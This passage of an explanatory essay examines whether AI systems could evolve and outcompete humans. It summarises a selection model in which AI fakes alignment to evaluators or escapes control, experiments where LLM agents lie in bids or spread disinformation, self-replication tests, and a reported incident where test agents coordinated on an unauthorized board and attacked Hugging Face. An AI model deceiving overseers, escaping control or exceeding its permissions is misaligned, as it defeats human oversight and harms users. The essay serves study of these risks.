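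That paper also suggests a faster process involving businesses. Firms vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to another city, hire new staff and so produce a second firm much like the first. Competition would favour the combinations of firm and AI that made the most reliable copies. Restaurant chains already do something similar with a printed manual, which makes this proposal easier to believe than the one about devices. But it is less comforting for people, because such a firm would need staff but no particular person. Rainey expects it to select, train and keep those who follow the AI's routines. If AI later learned to do their jobs, the firm could stop hiring.

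### What the parts of a new individual lose

The parts of a new individual usually lose autonomy. Genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that the partner that starts a merger may not end up controlling it. Humans could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria did, and having created AI would not protect them.

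Hochberg is less worried about such a change. According to the Max Planck Institute, he says it would not necessarily be threatening, because in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms of organization resulted. This is true of cells, but people, unlike the mitochondria inside cells, have plans and wishes, so a stable arrangement in which nobody could refuse an AI's instructions would be a serious loss to them.

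A merger could also go wrong in more familiar ways. Rainey fears that a government or religious group would interfere with what parents passed on, so that every child's device promoted that group's goals. He also points out that something produced within a lineage can escape and harm it. Tasmanian devils, for example, suffer from a contagious cancer that began in one animal's cells and now spreads between devils as a separate lineage.

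Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human and an AI could have some properties of a single evolutionary unit and still need further organization to form a single mind. Human thinking might therefore survive inside such a unit, though perhaps with little influence over what the unit did.

### Why dependence alone does not make AI helpful

Humans and AI could also depend on each other without merging. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would need them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea with a mathematical model and find that need is not enough.

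Suppose ten AI lineages all rely on people to repair their data centres, and one uses some of its resources to keep people healthy. All ten benefit from healthy repair workers, but only one gives up resources, so it grows more slowly than the other nine and loses ground to them. Helpful behaviour can spread only if people give helpful AI something that other AI does not get.

In the model, that something is mainly rescue after a failure. Copies of an AI system share software, hardware and power supplies, so one fault can disable many of them together. Lo and Zhao count AI in "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Time passes in cycles of training and deployment that last from three months to a year. The model has these parts:

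- An **aligned action** provides a service to people, such as public-health work, at the cost of a fraction c of the resources an instance would otherwise spend on producing new instances. The word describes what the system does, whatever its goals are.
- A **self-directed action** spends all those resources on new instances.
- A **shared failure** strikes all instances at once, with probability p in each cycle.
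- **Human restoration**, h<sub>H</sub>, is how many new instances an old one leaves after a failure if people help it.
- **Autonomous restoration**, h<sub>A</sub>, is how many it leaves after a failure without human help.
- **Targeting accuracy**, s, is the probability that people help an aligned instance. They help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s is 1 if they never make a mistake and 0.5 if they help at random.

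If a self-directed instance leaves m new instances in a normal cycle, the averages are:

| Action | After a shared failure | In a normal cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | s × h<sub>H</sub> + h<sub>A</sub> | m × (1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) × h<sub>H</sub> + h<sub>A</sub> | m |

Alignment therefore works like insurance, in that it slightly disadvantages a lineage in most cycles but helps it after a failure. It can benefit the lineage in the long run even if it lowers the average number of new instances, because growth compounds and a lineage that a failure nearly wipes out has to regrow from the few instances left.

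### How much alignment selection favours

Each lineage inherits a tendency to take the aligned action in some share of cases. Lo and Zhao calculate the share, f\*, that gives the fastest long-run growth. When people help only after failures and offer no rewards in normal cycles, it is

f\* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>)/r

where r = 2s − 1, the difference between an aligned and a self-directed instance's chances of getting help. The formula applies if s is above 0.5. A result below zero means no alignment, and a result above one means full alignment.

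Lo and Zhao call p/c the hedge. It is the value of alignment as insurance, and it rises when failures are more common or helping people is less burdensome. The next term, leakage, is the help people mistakenly give to self-directed instances. The last, substitution, is how far a lineage's ability to restore itself replaces the help it could earn from people.

Suppose a failure has a 0.02 probability per cycle, alignment uses 5% of an instance's resources, and people target with 90% accuracy, so r is 0.8. The hedge is then 0.02/0.05 = 0.40, and leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.12. If AI cannot restore itself, substitution is zero, and selection favours an aligned share of about 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, or 28%.

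A comparison of three lineages over 100 cycles, with failures in two of the cycles, shows why an intermediate share does best. In this comparison, each instance that people help leaves one new instance after a failure, and AI cannot restore itself.

| Share of aligned actions | New instances per old one after a failure | Final size, relative to the lineage that never helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 1.0 |
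| 28% | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The lineage that always helps survives failures best, but it loses more by helping in the other 98 cycles than it gains during failures. The lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal cycles but loses nine tenths of its instances in each failure.

The favoured share falls quickly as people target less accurately or AI becomes better at restoring itself. The next table uses the same failure probability and cost.

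| Targeting accuracy | AI cannot restore itself | AI's own capacity is 10% of the human one | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 28% | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 90% accuracy, alignment disappears once AI's capacity exceeds about 23% of human capacity. AI could still benefit greatly from people at that point, but it would lose more than it gained by helping them.

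Rewarding good behaviour in normal cycles greatly changes the result. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours full alignment if r × B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output. This resembles Hamilton's rule, except that r measures how accurately rewards are targeted rather than relatedness. In the example, a reward of 6.25% is enough, however rare failures are and however well AI can restore itself. Regular rewards therefore protect people much better than the promise of rescue, as long as people can recognize good behaviour and still have something AI can use.

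### How AI could come to need people less

An AI lineage could spend resources on its own backup systems instead of on people. Lo and Zhao find that when building this capacity takes resources, selection favours whichever option gives more protection for the same sacrifice, rather than a gradual shift from one to the other. In their example, a lineage that gives up 1% of its normal output to help people gains protection worth 16% of human restoration capacity. If technology improved until the same 1% provided more protection through autonomous restoration, selection would favour abandoning alignment altogether.

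AI could also become less dependent on humans by becoming more numerous. If human repair crews can do only a fixed amount of work, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. Suppose AI's own capacity starts at 5% of the human capacity available to each instance. With five times as many instances, that figure rises to 25%, which is past the limit of 23%, even though no AI has become better at restoring itself. This applies to help that people have to divide among instances, such as replacing hardware, but not to software patches, which work for any number of copies.

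### Why people might stop rewarding helpful AI

Telling helpful AI from unhelpful AI takes effort, but if a careful customer's choices make AI safer, careless customers benefit too. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and people tend to leave others to provide it. In the model, if everyone benefits equally, the careful customers gradually disappear.

If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many of them there are at the start. With the same failure probability and cost, people must on average be correct about 78% of the time before selection favours any alignment. If careful people are correct 90% of the time and everyone else helps at random, at least 69% of people must be careful to reach that average. Below that share, being careful achieves nothing, so people have even less reason to be careful.

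Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads through differences in how many children people have. Human behaviour changes much faster and more flexibly than that, because people can learn to be careful or pay someone else to be careful for them. Most people cannot test food for bacteria, but governments employ inspectors who can. The model is a good argument for such institutions, but a weaker argument that human carefulness is bound to disappear.

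### When some alignment is too little

Even if selection favours some alignment, people may need more. Lo and Zhao assume that human population growth consists of a natural rate plus an effect of AI:

human growth = natural growth + exposure × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm)

Here f is the aligned share. Benefit is the effect of aligned actions on human growth, harm is the effect of self-directed actions on it, and exposure rises with the amount of AI per person. If exposure can rise without limit, people eventually need an aligned share above harm/(benefit + harm). That threshold is 50% if the two effects are equally strong, so a share of 28% is too low. It falls to 25% if the benefit is three times the harm, and 28% is then just enough.

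How much alignment people would get is unknown, because nobody can yet measure these quantities. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. In a world where AI could not restore itself, only 2.4% of the combinations produced enough alignment without rewards, and 36.4% did with a reward worth 20% of normal output. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of human survival, and a different choice of ranges gave 99.7%.

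AI's dependence on people can protect them even when it doesn't make AI helpful. If AI cannot restore itself at all, an AI population that drives human numbers down also loses the people who restore it. Later failures then shrink the AI population, which reduces the harm to people and lets their numbers recover. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such AI cannot drive the human population to zero. This part of Butler's conjecture holds up best, but it concerns only survival, and people could still go through repeated collapses.

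The protection requires AI to depend on humans almost totally. Suppose an AI population grows by half in every normal cycle, and only one instance in a million survives a failure without human help. If one cycle in 50 brings a failure, the other 49 multiply the population about 425 million times, so it still ends the period more than 400 times as large as it began. An AI population with even this slight ability to recover could keep growing while humanity declined.

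When AI can grow without people, a larger human population still means more restoration and therefore more alignment, which helps the human population grow. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. Chance can decide which of these happens. In 52% of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, five failures struck in the first human generation, which slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to grow. In an unsuccessful run, only one failure struck, and the human population declined towards zero.

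### Whether human control can make alignment last

At present people also decide which AI systems to copy. Lo and Zhao model this control as a penalty: a system leaves fewer new instances if evaluators judge it self-directed. A system can comply, remain self-directed, "display" (spend resources to look aligned), or "escape" (spend resources to spread where people have no control).

In the example, compliance reduces a system's output by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems they test. The table shows the growth of each type as a fraction of its growth without penalties or lost output.

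| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A lighter penalty makes it worthwhile to ignore the rules. A heavier one favours display, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, while systems that fake compliance perfectly are never punished. Better evaluation would solve this more reliably than harsher punishment. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, compliance would do best even under the maximum penalty.

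Even successful control may not have a lasting effect. Suppose aligned and self-directed systems are equally common when controls end, alignment reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per cycle, and people then help both kinds equally. If failures are rare, aligned systems would make up only about 7% of the total after 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation.

If people continue to favour aligned systems after failures, alignment fades more slowly and need not disappear. In three sets of simulations, the aligned share was falling towards final levels of 48%, 20% and 38%, but it still averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after controls ended. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. A government that relaxed its controls might therefore see reassuring results for decades, even if alignment was falling towards a dangerous level.

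People could also lose the ability to control AI. Lo and Zhao consider people who maintain skills that work without AI, which is a burden but leaves them better off than others when AI fails. As failures become rarer, these skills become less valuable and fewer people keep them. Reliable AI could therefore weaken people's ability to penalize bad AI.

### What the model leaves out

The 28% in the main example depends on the instances in a lineage acting independently, so that some help people while others do not. But copies of the same model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case where all instances of a lineage take the same action in each cycle, and find that selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the example's numbers it favours none, as the comparison of three lineages suggests. The lineage that always helped ended up half the size of the one that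 never did.

The failures are also hypothetical. A probability of 0.02 per cycle means an average of one failure every 12 to 50 years, depending on the cycle's length, and each failure would have to eliminate every instance unless someone restored it. Lo and Zhao have no record of comparable events from which to estimate their frequency. Most of their results also assume that AI has already reached the behaviour that selection favours, and reaching it could take many human generations.

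In other ways the model understates how much AI needs people today. In normal cycles its AI population multiplies at the same rate however many people there are. In reality people build the chips, run the power stations and pay for the services, so a sharp fall in human numbers would hurt AI long before the next failure. This dependence makes present-day AI a much less plausible threat to human survival than the AI in the model. It doesn't solve the problem of the ten lineages, though, because a healthy workforce would still benefit lineages that had done nothing to support it.

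The weakest part of the model is its "reduced-form" account of human growth. Lo and Zhao specify the overall effect of AI on human numbers without modelling food, land, work or prices. Population growth is also a poor measure of how well people are doing, since many rich countries have low birth rates. Lo and Zhao acknowledge the simplification and present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

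They also assume that self-directed AI harms people, and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant. If AI used nothing that people needed, it could do almost no harm, and people could survive alongside a growing population of such machines even if none of them were aligned.

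## Whether AI systems evolve traits that nobody chose

If people breed AI successfully, populations of AI systems should acquire the traits people select, and harmful traits should become rarer as developers notice them. If breeding fails, traits that nobody selected should also spread, sometimes making the traits people wanted rarer. Researchers have begun to test these predictions by letting small populations of AI agents multiply under known rules.

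Both sides expect a population to acquire whatever traits its environment rewards, so the informative results are about traits that the rules did not reward. Boudry sets a demanding standard for deception. He would want to see deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness inherited and advantageous in the environment where selection happens.

### Parasites and robots

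In Tierra, a digital evolution system that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, small programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processing time. Copying sometimes introduced errors. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions, and soon programs of about 45 instructions evolved that could not copy themselves and used a neighbour's copying code instead. These parasites were shorter, so they took less time to copy. Other programs evolved resistance to them, and some began to exploit the parasites in turn.

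Nobody had written Tierra's parasites or rewarded them. Tierra was a small ecosystem scenario, since no human judged the programs, and Boudry accepts that its arms races and deception closely resembled those of living things, though he adds that its programs stayed in a confined environment. They also began with an ancestor that could already reproduce. According to *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, researchers typically start such systems with handwritten replicators, and many other experiments build copying into the rules. Tierra is therefore good evidence of what can evolve once software reproduces, but little evidence of how easily software would start reproducing.

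Unchosen traits also appear when people do the selecting. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe robots that researchers bred for driving efficiently around a maze. The robots were round and could drive in either direction, and the scoring favoured neither. But the best ones evolved to drive with the side that had more sensors in front, because robots going the other way tended to hit corners. They also evolved to drive at about half their top speed, because their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots detected walls too late.

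Evolution can remove useful traits as well as add them. In another experiment, robot predators became so good at chasing robot prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls. They nearly always caught the prey before reaching a wall, so avoiding walls no longer affected how many offspring they left. AI systems could lose a safe habit in the same way if developers stopped testing for it, even if nobody selected against it.

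Groups of ten robots also evolved to push tokens towards a wall. Moving a large token took at least two robots and earned all ten members of the group one point each. A small token earned one point, which went only to the robot that pushed it. In groups of unrelated robots, the robots specialized in small tokens, although the group would have gained far more from large ones. The researchers had set the rewards but did not aim to produce robots that passed up the larger gain.

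### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with agents built on a language model. Each population had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in the population tried the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one result from the other.

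The researchers ran two markets, ten times each. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The markets differed in what they charged for:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and the length of the answer cost nothing.
- In the token market, each token the agent produced (a word or part of a word) cost one unit, and a wrong answer cost nothing.

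The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents could not plan to survive, because they had no memory, received no feedback, and had no information about the payments or the bankruptcies. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

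Selection was strong at first. An average agent in the accuracy market got 37% of answers right, lost 215 units a round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. It needed to get 80% right to break even. In the token market, an agent using 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and needed to cut its use to 100 tokens to break even.

The researchers also ran a neutral condition, without money, ten times. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The averages for the first and last rounds were as follows.

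| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged for | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The inherited prompts were in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. Prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. One in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", and another included the phrase "Silence is mandatory". The average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units in the last round, so that population would probably have kept changing in longer runs.

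### Selection or rewriting

A language model asked to vary a prompt may tend to make it longer or more careful. If so, the population would change even if survival were random. In the Price equation, this tendency belongs to the transmission term and the bankruptcies belong to the selection term. The neutral condition measures only the transmission term.

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral runs. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out some bias in the rewriting. If the whole rise was real, it could account for about half of the 57-point gain in the accuracy market. It could not explain why accuracy fell to 57 points below the neutral level in the token market, because selection there would have had to overcome an upward bias.

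The researchers compared the final rounds and could attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The exception was the increase in token use in the accuracy market, which was not clearly larger than in the neutral runs.

They also traced every agent back to one of the 20 founders. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. The leading lineage made up an average of 93% of the final population in the token market, 47% in the accuracy market and 32% in the neutral condition. Strong selection can therefore quickly remove most of a population's variety.

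### Traits that change together

The token market penalized length but not mistakes. Accuracy collapsed because a model that writes out its working uses more tokens and gets more answers right. Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It was almost as strong in the neutral runs, so it came from the underlying model rather than from selection.

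Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that selecting AI for intelligence will also make it more deceptive. Their warning depends on a mechanism of this kind. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in AI agents within 25 rounds, but it provides no evidence that intelligence and deceptiveness are correlated.

It is also true only in a limited sense that nobody chose the wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues picked arithmetic because they knew that writing out the steps improves accuracy, yet their token market rewarded nonsense in full. Someone who thinks breeding works could reply that the breeders got exactly the behavior they rewarded, and that penalizing mistakes produced agents that were right 94% of the time.

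That reply assumes buyers can recognize mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some fields people cannot or do not check the answers. A client who gets legal advice from an AI sees the bill at once but may not discover an error for years. In such a market, selection would favor cheap systems immediately but accurate ones only later, if at all.

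The experiment also differs from the feared kind of evolution in other ways. The researchers built the copying into the market, and no agent tried to survive or reproduce. The underlying model never changed, and only a paragraph of instructions evolved. The agents did not communicate or trade with one another, and the researchers tested only one model. Pilgrim and colleagues note that low-effort, useless answers resemble selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense. Such answers are a reason to distrust a badly designed market, but the agents that give them are no threat to humanity.

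### Generosity across generations

Unchosen traits can also be good for others. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. Everyone gained if everyone gave, but each agent did better in the short run by keeping what it had. No two agents met twice, so giving could benefit the donor only through its reputation. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, and how that partner had treated someone else before.

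After 12 rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the others, read the survivors' strategies and devised their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three language models. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little on average with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. The opening gift in a typical Claude strategy rose from 40% of the agent's resources in the first generation to 62% in the last, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%.

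All three populations had the same rule for survival, so the rule alone did not determine what evolved. The starting point may also have mattered. In the first generation, Claude's agents gave an average of 50% to 54% in the three runs where cooperation took hold, and 44% and 47% in the two where it did not. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold for initial giving, though five runs are too few to establish one.

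When agents could spend their own resources to reduce another agent's, populations of Claude agents tended to do even better, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and made one another much poorer. The option to punish can therefore support cooperation in one population but damage another.

This experiment had no neutral condition. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the way each model tends to revise a strategy may explain much of the difference. Unlike Pilgrim's agents, these agents could also reason about how to win, because they were given the rules, including that the best half would survive.

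The results weaken any claim that competition must make AI systems selfish towards one another. They don't show that the systems would be generous to people, who took no part in the game. Vallinder and Hughes warn that cooperation among AI agents is not always desirable, since agents working for different firms might collude to raise prices.

### Competition for approval and for contracts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for deception directly. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons for their choices.

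Trained models usually became more persuasive, and most kinds of harmful content increased. After the second kind of training, for instance, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80.

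El and Zou describe this as a trade of alignment for success, but not all of their figures fit that description well. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% as the posts became more popular. In the sales task, one version of Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% after training, with almost no gain in success: it won only 50.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the training process rather than from what audiences like.

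Real people shown pairs of product descriptions by El and Zou chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. A company that selected advertisements by sales alone could therefore end up with a model like this, and might not notice a small increase in false claims.

Agents bidding for contracts deceived far more often. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents private descriptions of their own abilities and had them compete for a client that saw only their public statements. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. The study used six models and 50 scenarios, and GPT-4o served as both the client and the auditor that checked for lies.

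Before this revision, the agents told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions, even though their instructions did not mention deception. Afterwards, they did so in 90% to 98%. How often the agents lied within a session, and how often they won, changed more. GPT-5's share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate from 6% to 48%. Most of the deception was therefore present before any "evolution", and the revision made it more frequent and perhaps more effective.

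Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in evolutionary theory means one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. Testing that would require adding a few honest agents to a population of deceivers and running enough generations to see which spread. In this experiment, each agent revised its instructions once and no agent replaced another, so the results are evidence about what agents learn from one attempt, not about whether deception is stable.

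After being asked to favour honesty when reflecting, Gemini won every contract, and a smaller share of its turns contained lies. But the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that had reflected without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Either the guidance concentrated the lies in fewer turns, or the auditor misclassified honest persuasion as deception.

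They also found that deceptive strategies transferred better to new situations. When Gemini and Qwen developed a strategy for deceiving in one scenario, they won with it in all nine others. Qwen won only two thirds of the time with a strategy developed for honesty. If this held more generally, deception would have an advantage in a changing market. But the client in these experiments could not check anything, consult earlier customers or refuse to hire a liar again.

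The four experiments compare with Boudry's standard as follows.

| Experiment | Trait measured | How it could be inherited | What competed | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Accuracy | Rewritten prompts | Agents, for survival | 25 rounds |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Generosity | Advice from survivors | Agents, for survival | 10 generations |
| El and Zou | False or harmful messages | Training of one model | Messages, for approval | One pass of training |
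| Ying and colleagues | Lies in bids | An agent's own revised instructions | Agents, for contracts | One revision |

None of the designs meets it, but researchers could come much closer by combining them. They could let agents bid for contracts, remove those that go bankrupt, copy the successful ones and vary how often clients check the claims. Boudry's view implies that honesty would spread once checking was reasonably good, while Hendrycks's implies that skilled liars would often get through.

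### How near AI is to reproducing unaided

In all these experiments, people or their software did the copying. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) argues that computers cannot succeed humans by evolution until they replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. It distinguishes replication from self-improvement, because a program that rewrites itself is still only one program. The paper's condition is stricter than evolution requires, since selection can act on things that people copy, but it is closer to what AI would need to keep evolving against people's wishes.

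The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured parts of AI models' ability to replicate themselves. In *RepliBench* (2025), it divided replication into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on another computer and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks. The same was true for the hardest versions of nine of the 20. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

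AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It cautioned that the tests took place in simplified, controlled environments and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Newer models are more capable, so these results are a poor guide to the limits of AI in late 2026.

A model's success rates on separate tasks overstate its ability to complete the whole replication process. Suppose replication has four stages and a model has a 60% chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, it completes all four about 13% of the time. If each copy could make five attempts before somebody removed it, it would leave an average of 0.65 new copies, and the population would die out. With ten attempts it would leave 1.3, and the population would grow. A modest improvement in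 skill or a modest delay in removal can therefore be enough to make a shrinking population grow.

To evolve, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. The preprints that Müller and colleagues cite report unauthorized copying, which would count as evolution only if some copies spread better because of inherited differences. Even without evolving, a thousand identical copies of a program could be a serious security problem.

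### Unauthorized action at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

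The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can work together to do things their developers neither asked for nor wanted. It is much weaker evidence that they evolve, because METR described coordination among agents that were already running. Evolution would require those agents to leave descendants that inherited whatever made the attack succeed.

Such an incident could still lead to inheritance in at least two ways. Agents that shared a successful method by message would be passing it on culturally, which Lewontin's conditions allow, although the method would be lost if people shut down all the agents and deleted the messages. Developers could also pass the behaviour on by accident if their training rewarded the high scores it produced. A company would then be copying the trait, and could look for it and train against it.

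Boudry and his critics disagree about how much an AI's evolutionary history would matter if it did escape. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI, after the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry objects that natural selection had been making the virus's lineage more transmissible in other animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. In their reply, Müller and colleagues accept this difference but say they meant that people knew the routes by which a new disease could reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly.

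An escaped AI might spread competently in its first generation, because a language model starts out with much of what people have written about computers. Boudry is right that it would lack a virus's long record of surviving in the wild, but such a record matters most to something that cannot reason. The AI's ability to spread would come from training, so natural selection would be acting on a capable system from the beginning.

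### What computer viruses can tell us

Boudry's best real-world evidence is his comparison with computer viruses and worms, which he calls a natural experiment in a reply to a reader of his essay. They have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and some change their own code to avoid detection, yet they have not taken over the internet.

This is good evidence that self-copying software does not automatically overwhelm its surroundings, and that defenders can keep up with it for a long time. It is weaker evidence about evolution because, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, most viruses copy themselves without varying. Those that do alter their code mostly do so to disguise themselves, as their programmers intended. Important improvements come from people writing new viruses. Viruses may therefore have shown no open-ended evolution only because they lack useful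 variation, since a random change to a working program usually breaks it.

Language models can supply such variation. In Pilgrim's market, a model that was given no information about the payments rewrote prompts into new ones that still worked, and some of these survived much better than the prompts they came from. An AI agent that could copy itself and rewrite its instructions would have this source of variation, which ordinary computer viruses lack, so their record does not show that such an agent would fail to evolve.

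Viruses, however, have the advantage of being small enough to run unnoticed on ordinary computers, whereas an advanced AI model needs a lot of specialized hardware. The reader Boudry was replying to pointed out that every processor belongs to somebody who wants to use it, and that an AI would have trouble hiding the theft of enough computing power to improve itself. An agent could avoid this by copying only its instructions and memory and renting access to a company's model. It would then need less hardware of its own to spread, but the company could cut it off.

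Another reader compared escaped AI with biological viruses, which often become less harmful as they adapt to a host, because a dead host can't spread the virus. Boudry agreed that selection acts on transmission, not on harm as such. The comparison is reassuring only where harm interferes with spreading. A program that crashed its host computers would leave fewer copies, and so would one that alarmed people enough to make them hunt it down. A program that slowly drained bank accounts or gave its users bad advice might spread just as well as a harmless one.

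## Whether humans and AI would live off the same resources

The argument that AI will outcompete humans also depends on a third premise, that AI needs what humans need, whether it has escaped human control or remains obedient. Testing this premise requires an account of how humans make a living.

### Two accounts of how humans live

John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a cognitive niche, and Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, explains how this would work. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would benefit from keeping it. Prey therefore evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences, all over many generations. Humans can invent a trap or a way of removing a poison within a lifetime, while the plants and animals they eat can respond only by evolving.

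Pinker's example is how Yanomamö hunters catch armadillos, which live in deep burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognize an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance. They fill it with smoke from burning termite nest and seal the other entrances where smoke comes out. Once, after they had dug several holes and missed the animal, one man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it. His companions listened for the knot, dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Armadillos could not have evolved a defence against that method, because someone had just thought of it.

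If this account is right, AI would threaten people by devising strategies faster than they could respond. The comparison with prey exaggerates the danger, because people, unlike prey, can respond within a lifetime. If a program invents a new kind of fraud in an hour and banks take a month to block it, the program's advantage lasts a month, while the armadillo's disadvantage lasts for thousands of generations. A month's delay could still be dangerous if the program invented another fraud every hour.

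Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is clever enough to live by reasoning alone. They describe Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. The crew had food for three years, an extensive library and two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and his crew survived.

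On this view, people depend on knowledge built up over generations, often without understanding why it works. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from poisoning, but they give other reasons for doing it. Such knowledge is easy to lose. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older members of an isolated Inuit group in Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could no longer make them, and they went without for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced them.

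AI would mainly take over solving new problems if Pinker is right, or storing and passing on what people know if Boyd and colleagues are right. Language models could easily take on the second role because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But intelligence is less decisive in the cultural account, so a very intelligent system could still fail, as Franklin's crew did, if nobody had written down what it needed to know.

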